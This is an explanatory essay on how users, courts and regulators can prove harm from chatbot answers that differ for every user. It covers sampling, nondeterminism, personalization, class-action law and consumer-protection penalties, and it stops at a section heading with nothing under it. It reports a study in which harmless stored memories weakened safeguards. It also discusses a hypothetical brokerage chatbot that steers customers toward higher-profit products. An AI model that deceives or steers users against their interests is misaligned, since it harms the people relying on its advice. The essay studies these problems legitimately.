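# Proving population-level harm from AI outputs that differ for every user

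## What has to be proved when every user gets a different answer?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece according to probabilities. Two people who type the same question usually get different answers, and so does one person who types it twice. When a drug or a car part injures people, investigators can examine a single sample, because every buyer received more or less the same thing. But millions of people can use one chatbot without any two receiving the same text, so reading one answer, or even a hundred, can't settle whether the chatbot harms its users as a group.

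Users, regulators and safety evaluators all talk about "harm" from AI outputs that differ for every user, but they don't all need to prove the same thing. Users who believe a chatbot injured them may want to sue together, which in the United States requires class certification, a court's decision that many people's claims may be tried as one. Regulators have to decide whether a company broke a safety or consumer protection rule, often without any injured person in front of them. Safety evaluators, who test models inside AI companies or for outside institutes, want to know before a model's release what will go wrong afterwards.

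### How a model draws an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets to control how much randomness is allowed. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

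Suppose a user describes a sudden, violent headache, which can signal bleeding around the brain, and only two next tokens are possible (the numbers here are invented). One has a score of 5 and leads to "go to the emergency department". The other has a score of 1 and leads to "lie down in a dark room". The dangerous token has a probability of 1.8% at a temperature of 1 and about 1 in 3,000 at 0.5. Its probability is above zero at every positive temperature, and once the software picks a token, the rest of the answer builds on it.

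The output distribution is the range of answers a model could give to one input, with the probability of each. Nobody can write it out in full, because Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible sequences of just 20 tokens. A tester can instead sample many answers and measure the share that have the feature of interest. That share estimates the chance that a sampled answer to a given query shows a given behavior, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

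On most commercial servers, answers to the same prompt can vary even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He requested 1,000 answers at temperature zero to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different ones. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

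The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are online, affects the order of addition. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a last-digit difference is enough to swap them, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports the same finding for current systems. After He rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that making answers repeatable slows one widely used serving program by about 34% on average. Operators could therefore make answers repeatable if they or a court considered it important enough, though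 repeatable answers can still be dangerous.

### Chance and personalization

The input has been fixed so far, but in a real product it rarely is, because the model receives much more than the user's latest message. It also receives context, which consists of hidden instructions from the operator, earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved web pages and stored memories. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), operators often insert those memories as a flat list of facts about the user, whether or not they are relevant to the question. Two users who type identical words then send the model different inputs, so their answers are drawn from different output distributions.

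Personalization is any change in a system's answers caused by information it has or infers about the user. Older recommendation systems personalized by choosing from a fixed set of items that an auditor could list. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) points out that personalization in a generative system changes the probabilities of all possible outputs. Personalization can also weaken safeguards. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless long-term memories substantially degraded safety across several models by making harmful requests look legitimate.

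The model version and the interface also change the distribution of answers, even when the system knows nothing about the user. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) put 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT and to the API, the programming interface that most testers use to reach the same models. It ran each question three times per interface, with no memory or history. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT asked the user for more information in 76% of runs, compared with 54% through the API. With GPT-5.4 the gap reversed, to 52% in ChatGPT and 77% through the API. The medical content differed less between interfaces. The additional medical concepts in two GPT-5.3 answers to the same question overlapped by about 65% when both came from the same interface and about 62% when they came from different ones. So most of the variation in medical content was chance, but the interface had a large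 effect on whether the chatbot asked about symptoms the user had left out.

Asking a chatbot the same question many times averages out the chance variation in its answers. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (2026) asked each question three times in identical words, and Gemini refused some questions once, some twice and some all three times. Three repetitions are too few to estimate well how often a given question leads to a refusal, but three hundred would give a good estimate.

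Drawing more answers from one context does not average out personalization. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of conversations about urgent symptoms come from users with a stored note that they get migraines, and that the note raises the rate of dangerous reassurance from 0.005% to 0.5%. A tester who draws a million answers from a blank account will find about 50 dangerous ones and estimate the rate for that account fairly accurately, at 0.005%. But the average across all users is about 0.01%, twice the tester's estimate, and the rate for users with the migraine note is a hundred times the estimate. To measure either of these rates, the tester has to sample users, or at least their contexts.

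Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, provide the best evidence that users get different answers in practice. They had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users paste set questions into their own logged-in accounts, then compared the answers with those from repeated API queries. When the question asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers and 35% of the users' answers. On one medical exam question, the users' answers covered all four options, including some the API never gave.

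The gap is too large to be explained by chance, but personalization may not account for all of it, because the users also had a different interface. When the three researchers gave the API model a short description of an invented user before each recommendation question and changed nothing else, its answers varied even more than those the real users received. Information about the user can evidently produce this much variation by itself. It is unclear how much of the 93-to-35 drop it accounts for, and both models are now old.

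### Four claims about one chatbot

People who say that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may be making any of four claims.

The capability claim is that the system can produce a given harmful output, and one genuine example proves it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such an example from an experiment with 1,298 participants in the UK. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a brain bleed. One was advised to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. A lawsuit can make the same kind of claim. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in the lung, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against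 OpenAI claims*. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT gave Winters harmful advice, but we still don't know how many other people got such advice.

The prevalence claim is that real users receive harmful outputs at a stated rate. Proving it requires counting those outputs in a known total of answers to prompts that users actually sent. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (2026), reviewers judged 28 of 300 answers about diabetic nerve pain (9.3%) unsafe or potentially unsafe. A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved such a figure. The method behind a 95% interval captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. If the 300 answers were independent draws, the interval would run from roughly 6.5% to 13%, but they weren't quite independent because five chatbots answered the same questions. The interval also covers only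 chance within that set of questions. The researchers chose the questions, so the interval can't correct for the difference between those questions and what patients type.

Bean and colleagues gave three models full written descriptions of ten medical scenarios, and the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When participants described the same scenarios in their own words, the same models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information.

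The disparity claim is that one group of users receives worse outputs than another. An overall rate can't establish or rule this out, because it can hide differences between groups, such as the hundredfold difference behind the 0.01% in the migraine example. The usual test holds the request constant and varies only the cue about who is asking, such as a name, a dialect or a stated identity. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) did this with Chilean names in three models and found differences in wording, stance and content, most consistently in answers about employment. Some differences are justified, since a history of migraine is relevant to advice about a headache. Whoever makes a disparity claim therefore also has to show that the answers got worse, not only that they changed.

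The last thing to prove is causation, meaning that people are worse off than they would have been without the outputs, or with a lawful system. Nobody can observe that counterfactual for a single person, which is why Bean and colleagues also had a control group, whose members could use any method they would normally use at home. Most relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants with a chatbot chose the right course of action, from staying home to calling an ambulance, in fewer than 44.2% of cases, and the control group did no better. Someone who counted only the chatbot users' mistakes would have blamed the chatbot for errors people make at about the same rate without it. However, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of identifying a relevant condition. The experiment therefore supports a causal claim about recognizing illnesses, but not about deciding what to do.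 The participants were imagining their symptoms and the models date from the GPT-4o era, so neither result measures injuries from a current chatbot.

### Counting injuries

A simple piece of accounting connects the claims:

expected injuries = conversations of the relevant kind × rate of harmful output × added probability of injury per harmful output

The middle factor comes from the prevalence claim. The last factor, the causal one, is the probability of injury after a harmful output minus the probability that the same people would have been injured without it. It is zero if they would have stayed home whatever the chatbot answered.

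Suppose users ask a chatbot 100 million times a year whether a symptom needs urgent care. One answer in 10,000 wrongly reassures someone who is in danger, and each such answer raises that person's probability of serious injury by 2 percentage points. These invented numbers imply 10,000 harmful answers and 200 extra injuries a year. An evaluator who ran 1,000 realistic test conversations before release would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers. Jones and colleagues note that evaluators typically test hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

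An error in any factor carries straight through to the result. If the number of conversations could be wrong by a factor of two, the rate by three and the added probability by five, the estimate spreads out like this:

| Invented figures | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations a year | 50 million | 100 million | 200 million |
| Harmful outputs per 10,000 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
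| Added probability of injury | 0.4% | 2% | 10% |
| Expected injuries a year | 7 | 200 | 6,000 |

The extremes assume that all three errors are in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the plausible range is closer to 25 to 1,600. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the added probability of injury, so a company that measured its rate of harmful output perfectly would still have a very uncertain estimate of the number of injuries.

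The rate of harmful answers depends on how "harmful" is defined. The reviewers classed only 6 of the 28 unsafe answers about diabetic nerve pain as major, so the rate is 9.3% if every unsafe answer counts and 2% if only major ones do. An estimate of total harm has to use the same definition for the rate and for the added probability of injury. Minor lapses are common and rarely injure anyone, so multiplying their rate by the danger of major ones inflates the total.

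Personalization also means that the added probability of injury has to be averaged over the people who receive harmful outputs, who may differ from other users. The users with the migraine note, for example, make up 1% of conversations and receive about half of all the dangerous reassurance. Suppose they also find "it's your migraine again" easy to believe, so that each such answer adds 20 percentage points to their probability of injury, while the average over all conversations stays at 2. Multiplying the averages still gives about 200 injuries, but calculating injuries separately for users with and without the note gives about 1,090.

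Even a correct total doesn't identify the victims. Suppose 10,000 people got harmful answers and 500 of them were injured, but 300 would have been injured anyway. The answers caused the other 200 injuries, but we can't tell from these totals which 200 people they injured. Those 200 are 40% of all the injuries. Epidemiologists call this percentage the attributable fraction, the share of injuries among exposed people that would not have happened without the exposure.

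The evidence for these factors comes from four sources. In statistical sampling, reviewers judge a random selection of outputs, which gives a rate with a known margin of error if the selection covers the right conversations. Company logs, which store prompts, outputs and related data, come closest to showing what users received, but the company holds them. In an audit study, outsiders send planned inputs to the live system and compare the answers. This suits the disparity claim because the auditors control what differs between accounts. Simulated users, usually language models with an assigned persona, can hold thousands of conversations cheaply. But when Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the chatbots scored better, and the results correlated only weakly with the human ones.

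## Can people who received different answers bring one claim?

Scott Winters sued OpenAI over advice that he says ChatGPT gave him. In a class action, a few named people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, most of whom take no part in the case. A US federal court allows this only after certifying the class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

Whether a court certifies a class often decides the dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Considers Whether Federal Courts May Certify Class Actions When Some...* (2025) explains that certification can put so much money at stake that a defendant settles even a weak case. A refusal can end the litigation, because suing alone may cost each member more than the claim is worth. A $100,000 claim is worth bringing if it costs $30,000 to litigate, but not if it costs $200,000. A case about a language model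 is likely to need expensive experts and a long fight over the company's records, and the members of a class can share those costs.

Varied answers make three of the requirements harder to meet. Commonality means the members share a question of law or fact whose answer matters to all their claims. Predominance, which applies to most classes seeking money, means the shared questions outweigh those a court would have to answer person by person. Standing, under Article III of the Constitution, requires a concrete injury, so a member without one can't collect damages in federal court.

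### One algorithm in place of many managers

The leading case on commonality is *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, brought on behalf of about 1.5 million women who worked for Wal-Mart. They alleged discrimination in pay and promotion decisions, which the company had left to the discretion of local managers. In 2011 the Supreme Court reversed the class certification 5 to 4, according to SCOTUSblog's *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*. The majority reasoned that managers use discretion in different ways, so proof that one discriminated doesn't show that another did.

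The women's lawyers had proposed that a court-appointed official examine a sample of the claims and that the court apply the results to the rest. Suppose 300 of 1,000 sampled claims were valid, with average back pay of $10,000 (invented numbers). The court would then assume 450,000 valid claims among the 1.5 million and order Wal-Mart to pay $4.5 billion. The majority called this "Trial By Formula" and rejected it because Wal-Mart would lose its right to defend itself against individual claims.

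If Wal-Mart had used one algorithm for all those decisions, the women would have had a much better argument for a class. An expert could have tested it for bias once, and the result would have been relevant to every employee it scored. Legal scholars call this the homogenizing effect of AI. The same effect appears in the antitrust suits against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. The tenants allege that landlords who used to set rents separately let a single system set them. The defendants answer that the software only recommended rents, and each landlord was free to reject them. If that's true, the case looks more like *Dukes*, where individual managers used their own discretion.

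AI can also increase the differences in what a company tells its customers. When a brokerage describes an investment falsely on its website, every reader sees the same false statement. If it replaces the page with a chatbot, one customer may get the false statement and another an accurate warning, so a court hearing a deception claim might have to read each conversation. The effect depends on what the chatbot replaced. Human brokers also tell different customers different things, so a company that replaces 500 brokers with one chatbot may have made a class action easier.

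Two customers with the same savings and preferences can also get different answers by chance. It is less clear that this should count against a class, because both customers faced the same output distribution. They have the same claim if the law forbids exposing customers to an unreasonable risk of bad advice, but if it forbids the bad advice itself, only the customer who received it has a claim. Personalization is a harder problem for the plaintiffs because it gives customers different distributions as well as different answers.

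### When a sample can prove a claim

The Supreme Court was more willing to accept sampling in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Workers at an Iowa pork plant wanted overtime pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson hadn't recorded that time, so the workers' expert analyzed 744 videotaped observations and estimated an average of 18 minutes a day in two departments and 21.25 minutes in the kill department. A second expert added these averages to each worker's timesheet.

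In an example from the opinion, available on FindLaw, a worker in the kill department had 39.125 recorded hours in a six-day week, and Tyson had already paid for one hour of dressing time. Adding the estimated 2.125 hours and subtracting the paid hour gives 40.25 hours, so Tyson owed a quarter of an hour of overtime. With 38 recorded hours, the total would be 39.125, below the 40-hour threshold, so Tyson would owe nothing.

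Writing for the majority, Justice Anthony Kennedy upheld the class of 3,344 workers. He reasoned that each worker, suing alone, would probably have needed the same study, because Tyson had failed to keep the records the law required. A sample that could support a verdict in each member's own case can also support one for the class. The women in *Dukes* couldn't pass this test, because a woman suing alone couldn't have won with testimony about other women's managers.

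In his dissent in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), Justice Clarence Thomas thought the workers failed the test too. He pointed out that workers in two departments took from 0.583 minutes to more than 10 to put on gear at their lockers. The study's average for the same task in the kill department was 6.4 minutes, but one worker there testified that he needed about 2. The workers' own expert found that 212 members had no overtime claim, and another 282 would have had none if the averages were even slightly too high.

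A class of chatbot users would have a harder time than the Tyson workers if it relied on a sample to prove who received bad answers. An average of 18 minutes can be a fair estimate for a worker who took 16 or 20. But if a study finds that 1% of a chatbot's answers about urgent symptoms are dangerous, each user still either received a dangerous answer or didn't, and a user with no other evidence can show only a 1% chance of having received one. Civil plaintiffs have to show that their version of events is more likely than not, so this user would lose an individual suit, and under Kennedy's test the sample therefore can't prove receipt for the class.

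Missing records are also a weaker reason to rely on averages here, because many users can open their old conversations and show the court what the chatbot wrote, which is better evidence than any average. If the company has deleted the conversations, the plaintiffs can argue that they are in the same position as the Tyson workers. But Tyson had a statutory duty to keep time records, and the plaintiffs would have to find a similar duty for chatbot logs.

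The same 1% figure could still help the class prove that the product was defective. One dangerous answer might be a fluke that no reasonable design would have prevented. Even a user suing alone might therefore need to show how often such answers occur with the current design and with a safer one. If so, the class could use the same study for that part of its case under Kennedy's test. The two sides would still dispute the study's size, as the music publisher Concord and Anthropic did in a copyright suit.

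### Members without an injury

The jury in *Tyson Foods* awarded $2.9 million, less than half of the $6.7 million that the experts' averages supported. It evidently thought that at least one average was too high, but no one could tell from the lump sum which one or by how much. Chief Justice John Roberts, who agreed with the majority, wrote separately that this uncertainty might make it impossible to keep the money from workers who had no claim. He noted that federal courts have no power to order relief for uninjured people, whether they sue alone or in a class.

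The Court applied that limit in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had put alerts in people's files labeling them as potential terrorists. SCOTUSblog reports that the company sent the files of 1,853 class members to businesses during the period at issue, and the Court found that these members had suffered a concrete harm. The other 6,332 members also had misleading alerts in their files, but TransUnion hadn't sent those files to anyone. The Court ruled that these members couldn't sue for damages over the alerts, even if the company had broken the law in the same way for everyone.

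A user who read dangerous medical advice, ignored it and recovered resembles someone whose file never left TransUnion. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 harmful answers caused 200 extra injuries. If the class consisted of everyone who received a harmful answer, 98% of its members would have no physical injury caused by the chatbot. If it consisted of everyone who asked about an urgent symptom, nearly all of its members would have received an acceptable answer.

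In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court left open whether a court can certify a class that includes uninjured people and remove them later. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit refuses to certify a damages class unless everyone within the class definition would have standing. Other appeals courts treat uninjured members as one factor in the predominance test. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, has allowed classes with more than a minimal number of uninjured members.

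The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in *Labcorp v. Davis*, a case about check-in kiosks that blind patients couldn't use without help. Labcorp argued that many blind visitors never wanted to use a kiosk, that identifying them would take thousands of small trials, and that plaintiffs add uninjured people to classes to force settlements. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh dissent invites more cases with uninjured class members* puts the potential liability at about $500 million a year. The patients replied that a court needs to check each member's injury only before awarding that member money, and that early in a case nobody may know which members are uninjured.

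The Court dismissed the case on June 5, 2025 without answering the question, as Orrick's *Supreme Court Declines to Resolve Circuit Split on Certifying Classes with Uninjured...* (2025) reports. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, and Bloomberg Law expects his approach to make large claims over intangible harms harder to bring. So for now, a chatbot class has better prospects in California than in the Eighth Circuit. But even there, a judge would want a workable way to identify the injured 2% before accepting that common questions predominate.

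Plaintiffs can avoid some of this by asking for a change to the chatbot instead of money. When everyone seeks the same court order, one plaintiff with standing is enough, though that person has to face a real prospect of future harm. Subscribers might also claim that they overpaid for a product that was less safe than advertised. Losing money is a concrete injury, and everyone who paid $20 a month lost it in the same way. Such a claim could succeed without proof that any particular subscriber received a bad answer, but it would recover part of the subscription price, not the cost of a stroke, and it would exclude people who used the free version.

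### The Self-Dealing Chatbot

The Self-Dealing Chatbot, a hypothetical case from the legal literature, shows how a company can clearly harm its customers even though none of them can prove it. A brokerage has a legal duty to put its customers' interests first, but its chatbot recommends higher-profit products to 5,000 of them. Expert evidence shows that a fair chatbot would have recommended those products to only 4,000, so the bias steered about 1,000 people into the wrong products.

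Nobody can tell which 1,000 customers got the recommendation because of the bias. A lawyer could run a customer's conversation through the same chatbot again, but it might recommend something else the second time. Running it through a fair chatbot wouldn't identify them either, because two equally fair systems could each recommend the products to 4,000 people without choosing the same 4,000. The evidence establishes only a 20% chance that the bias caused the recommendation to an average customer in the group. Scholars call this a probabilistic wrong, one that statistics can detect in a group but not in any particular member.

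What the brokerage owes then depends almost entirely on the legal rule. Suppose each steered customer lost $1,000, so that the real loss was $1 million, and suppose 50,000 people used the chatbot altogether:

| Rule | Who gets paid | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Each customer must prove that the bias steered them | Nobody | $0 |
| The court presumes that it steered everyone who got the recommendation | 5,000 people, $1,000 each | $5 million |
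| The law fixes damages of $100 for using a biased chatbot | 50,000 people, $100 each | $5 million |
| The court divides the real loss among those who got the recommendation | 5,000 people, $200 each | $1 million |

Only the last rule makes the brokerage pay for the harm it did. Davis's *Classwide Recoveries* (2014) argues that class actions are valuable because they can match a defendant's total liability to the harm it caused, even when nobody can practically identify which members of the group were harmed. The law professor David Rosenberg made a similar proposal for people exposed to toxic chemicals.

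Dividing the damages among all 5,000 people would pay 4,000 of them for a loss they never had and give the 1,000 real victims only a fifth of theirs. Courts have mostly been reluctant to divide damages this way without legislation, and Roberts's point about uninjured plaintiffs applies directly. Plaintiffs could reply that all 5,000 were injured, because each was entitled to loyal advice and received advice from a system built to favor the firm. Under *TransUnion*, courts consider whether an alleged injury closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognized, and courts have long made disloyal advisers give up their profits without requiring proof that the client lost money. This argument seems fairly good against a brokerage, but it is weaker against the operator of a general-purpose chatbot, who may owe users no duty of loyalty.

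Requiring individual proof also has odd effects on deterrence. If a fair chatbot would have recommended the products to only 2,400 people, the bias would account for 2,600 of the 5,000 recommendations, and every customer could claim a 52% chance of having been steered. A court that accepted statistics alone might then award all 5,000 the full $1,000. If the bias accounted for less than half of the recommendations, the court would award nothing, so a company whose chatbot was moderately biased could steer a million customers without paying any of them.

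Personalization can help plaintiffs with this problem. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 customers were retirees, and a fair chatbot would have recommended the products to only 100 of them. Each retiree then has an 80% chance of having been steered, compared with about 13% for the other 4,500 customers. The retirees could form their own class and argue that the bias more likely than not affected each of them. Their lawyers would need records showing what information the chatbot had about each customer, and enough data to estimate the fair rate for retirees separately.

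Sometimes no individual would have a valid claim even with perfect information. Suppose a company unlawfully trains a model on thousands of obscure books. The model would have been too poor to sell without any of them, but removing one author's book would not have changed the company's revenue, so no author can point to profits earned from their own work. Scholars call this an aggregate wrong, and something similar could happen with private data that is worth little until a company combines many people's records. US law generally doesn't let a class hold a claim that none of its members holds. Federal law also forbids using class procedure to enlarge anyone's substantive rights, which was part of the Court's objection to the formula in *Dukes*. A legislature would probably have to create the claim, although a court might stretch unjust enrichment, a flexible doctrine about profits that a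 defendant shouldn't keep, to cover it.

### Moving the violation away from the answer

Plaintiffs who received different answers do better when their claim is about something that was the same for all of them. This could be a decision the company made before any user typed a word, such as what data to train on, which safety tests to skip, or whether to feed stored memories into conversations about health. In existing copyright suits, for example, searching a dataset may be enough to show whether a company copied a book for training, while whether a model's output is too close to the book can depend on the passage, the prompt and whether the user was trying to get around a safeguard.

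In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup certified a class in July 2025 of copyright holders whose books Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The claim was about the downloading, so it didn't depend on what Anthropic's model Claude wrote for any particular user. A shared act doesn't guarantee a class, though. In a note for a New York University law journal, Chang argues that most copyright classes seeking actual damages from AI developers can't meet the current tests for predominance and standing.

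A lawsuit over a chatbot's design decision can cover too many people, because the decision may not affect every user. Skipping a medical safety test, for example, affects someone who asks about chest pain but not someone who asks for recipes. Rule 23 partly solves this by letting a court certify a single issue. A jury could decide once whether skipping the test was negligent, and injured users could then bring their own claims with that question settled. Each would still have to prove what the chatbot said and how it harmed them, which may cost more than a small claim is worth.

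Legislators can go further and make exposure to a system a violation in itself. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant alleged that software assessing his honesty in a video interview was an illegal lie detector under Massachusetts law. On that theory, CVS would be liable to everyone who took the test, whatever the software concluded about them. Similarly, a company can violate an Illinois law by collecting fingerprints, face scans or other biometric data without consent.

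Illinois also shows that this kind of liability can far exceed the harm. In a 2023 case over fingerprint scans, the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers, because each scan counted as a separate violation. The legislature changed the law the next year so that each person can recover only once. Standing is the other difficulty, since *TransUnion* held that breaking a statute isn't a concrete injury by itself. But Article III binds only federal courts, and state courts have their own rules on standing. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court allowed people to sue under the biometric law without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. A legislature that wanted chatbot users to have such a claim could allow suits in state court and set the damages low enough to keep the total near the real loss.

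Presuming causation directs compensation to people who received a suspicious answer, but in the brokerage example it makes the company pay five times the real loss. A court could reduce this overpayment by letting the company rebut the presumption. In some federal employment cases, once workers prove a general practice of discrimination, the employer has to show that it had lawful reasons for rejecting a particular worker. A brokerage could likewise show that a customer had asked for the high-profit product by name. But if the recommendation was partly random, the company may be no better able than the customer to show what a fair chatbot would have done. In those cases, a court could cap total damages at the estimated excess, which comes close to dividing the real loss.

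### What happened in *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley made the homogenizing argument in court in *Mobley v. Workday*. Mobley, who is over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He alleged that the software's recommendations discriminated against older applicants. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed a nationwide age discrimination case to go ahead on a preliminary basis for applicants aged 40 and over.

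Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications, had applied to different employers and had encountered different versions of its tools. Judge Lin agreed that they differed, but held that they shared a common question: whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged older people. She also treated the injury as the loss of a chance to compete on equal terms, so applicants did not have to prove at this stage that a fair system would have got them hired. This reasoning comes very close to treating the distribution of outputs, rather than any individual output, as the wrong.

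The ruling is a limited precedent for chatbot users. The court certified a collective action, whose members must be "similarly situated" and which requires less proof at this early stage than a Rule 23 class. People also have to opt in, and many don't. In *Tyson Foods*, which had both kinds of group, 444 workers joined the collective action, while the class automatically included 3,344. Workday can still ask the court to break up the group after the evidence has been gathered. Age discrimination law also lets workers challenge a policy for its effect on a group, whereas a person who sues over bad medical advice usually has to prove a personal injury.

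Personalized prices fall between hiring scores and chatbot answers. Each buyer has a receipt, and an overcharge is a financial loss, so standing is easier to show. But the buyers still have to prove what a lawful system would have charged them, and some may have paid less because of personalization. A formula that estimates each buyer's lawful price could supply that proof for the whole class, if it would also be good enough evidence in one buyer's case.

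### Arbitration and separate suits

Many users will never reach these tests because they have agreed not to join a class. Companies can include contract clauses that require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one at a time. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court stopped states from striking down such clauses merely because they rule out class actions. OpenAI's 2025 terms of use contain an arbitration clause and a class waiver for US consumers, who can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. Such a clause equally blocks a class whose members all received identical answers. It doesn't bind state attorneys general, who never agreed to the terms.

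People with severe injuries can sue without forming a class. California can coordinate suits from different counties before one judge when they share questions of law or fact, and it has done so for cases against OpenAI (JCCP 5431). The plaintiffs include users and bereaved families who blame ChatGPT for suicides and psychological harm. Their lawyers can share company documents and expert testimony, and a few early trials can help both sides estimate the value of the remaining cases. But each case remains separate, so the plaintiffs don't have to show that they received similar answers or that their shared questions predominate over individual ones. Each plaintiff can use the actual conversation as evidence.

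Each plaintiff also has to prove individual causation, and only large losses justify the expense. The 4,500 brokerage customers, who each have a 13% chance of having lost $1,000 to steering, would get nothing from coordination. Even a hundred successful suits would not establish how often ChatGPT harms people, since these plaintiffs sued because something went badly wrong.

In the European Union, a 2020 directive on representative actions lets consumer organizations and public bodies approved by a member state sue on consumers' behalf. The laws they can enforce now include the EU's AI Act. To have a court stop an unlawful practice, they don't need to prove that any individual consumer lost money or that the company was negligent. Compensation is harder to get, because national law determines how consumers join the action and what they have to prove about their losses.

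## What must regulators and safety evaluators show?

A U.S. state attorney general who sues a chatbot company doesn't need a certified class, because the plaintiff is the state. In *General Telephone v. EEOC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, could seek relief for a group of workers without satisfying Rule 23, because it was enforcing the law in its own name. State attorneys general enforce consumer protection statutes in much the same way, and the state's interest in having people obey its laws takes the place of a personal injury.

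Regulators can also demand a company's records before they sue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a group of attorneys general had requested information from OpenAI on a wide range of topics. Eight states sued the company four months later. A private plaintiff usually has to file a complaint, and often survive a motion to dismiss it, before seeing any internal documents.

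### Likely to mislead, likely to injure

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies two main tests, and most states have versions of them. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Because "likely" is enough in both tests, an enforcer can win without proving that anyone was injured. A small harm to many people can also count as substantial injury.

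What a state has to prove about deception depends on what the company told the public. If the company advertised a chatbot that never gives dangerous medical advice, one genuine dangerous answer would prove the advertisement false. A claim that the chatbot is "safe for teenagers" is harder to disprove, because a reasonable parent probably doesn't take it to mean that the chatbot never fails. The state would need some evidence of how often it fails with teenagers. But if the company said that it tests every model thoroughly before release, the relevant evidence is its testing records, and the state may not need to know anything about the answers users received.

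Unfairness is harder to prove because the court has to weigh injuries against benefits. In the earlier invented example, 100 million conversations about urgent symptoms led to 200 extra injuries. Suppose the same chatbot also kept 2,000 people from harm by persuading them to go to the hospital. A court might then find that the benefits outweigh the injuries, unless the company could have prevented the 200 injuries and still helped the 2,000 people. So a state has a much better case if it can point to a cheap safeguard that the company left out.

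Florida's unfairness test is broader than the FTC's. It also covers practices that offend established public policy and are immoral, unethical or oppressive, and a judge could find that a practice meets this description without any estimate of total injuries.

### Counting violations

A state may be able to prove that a company broke the law without counting anything, but the size of the penalty usually depends on a count. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 per willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The difficult question is what counts as one violation when a company makes a few public statements and its software then sends millions of different answers. The possibilities are very far apart (all the counts here are invented):

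| What counts as one violation | Number in Florida | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading public statement | 50 | $500,000 |
| A dangerous answer | 700 | $7 million |
| A child under 13 whose data the company collected unlawfully | 30,000 | $300 million |
| A user who relied on a misleading claim of safety | 5 million | $50 billion |

Only counting dangerous answers requires an estimate of how often the chatbot fails. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the maximum total penalty is between $2.3 million and $21 million, and a careful judge would probably award penalties only for the number of violations the state could prove. A state therefore has good reason to count people or statements instead. Judges can set the penalty per violation well below the maximum, so the $50 billion figure is not a realistic prediction.

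A California appeals court faced a similar problem in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted about 275,000 violations at $1,250 each, totaling $344 million. The appeals court upheld the penalties for printed materials but removed nearly $42 million for conversations between sales representatives and doctors, because the state had no evidence of what the representatives actually said. A state that counted chatbot conversations would face the same objection unless it had the logs or a representative sample of them.

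### The states' suits against OpenAI

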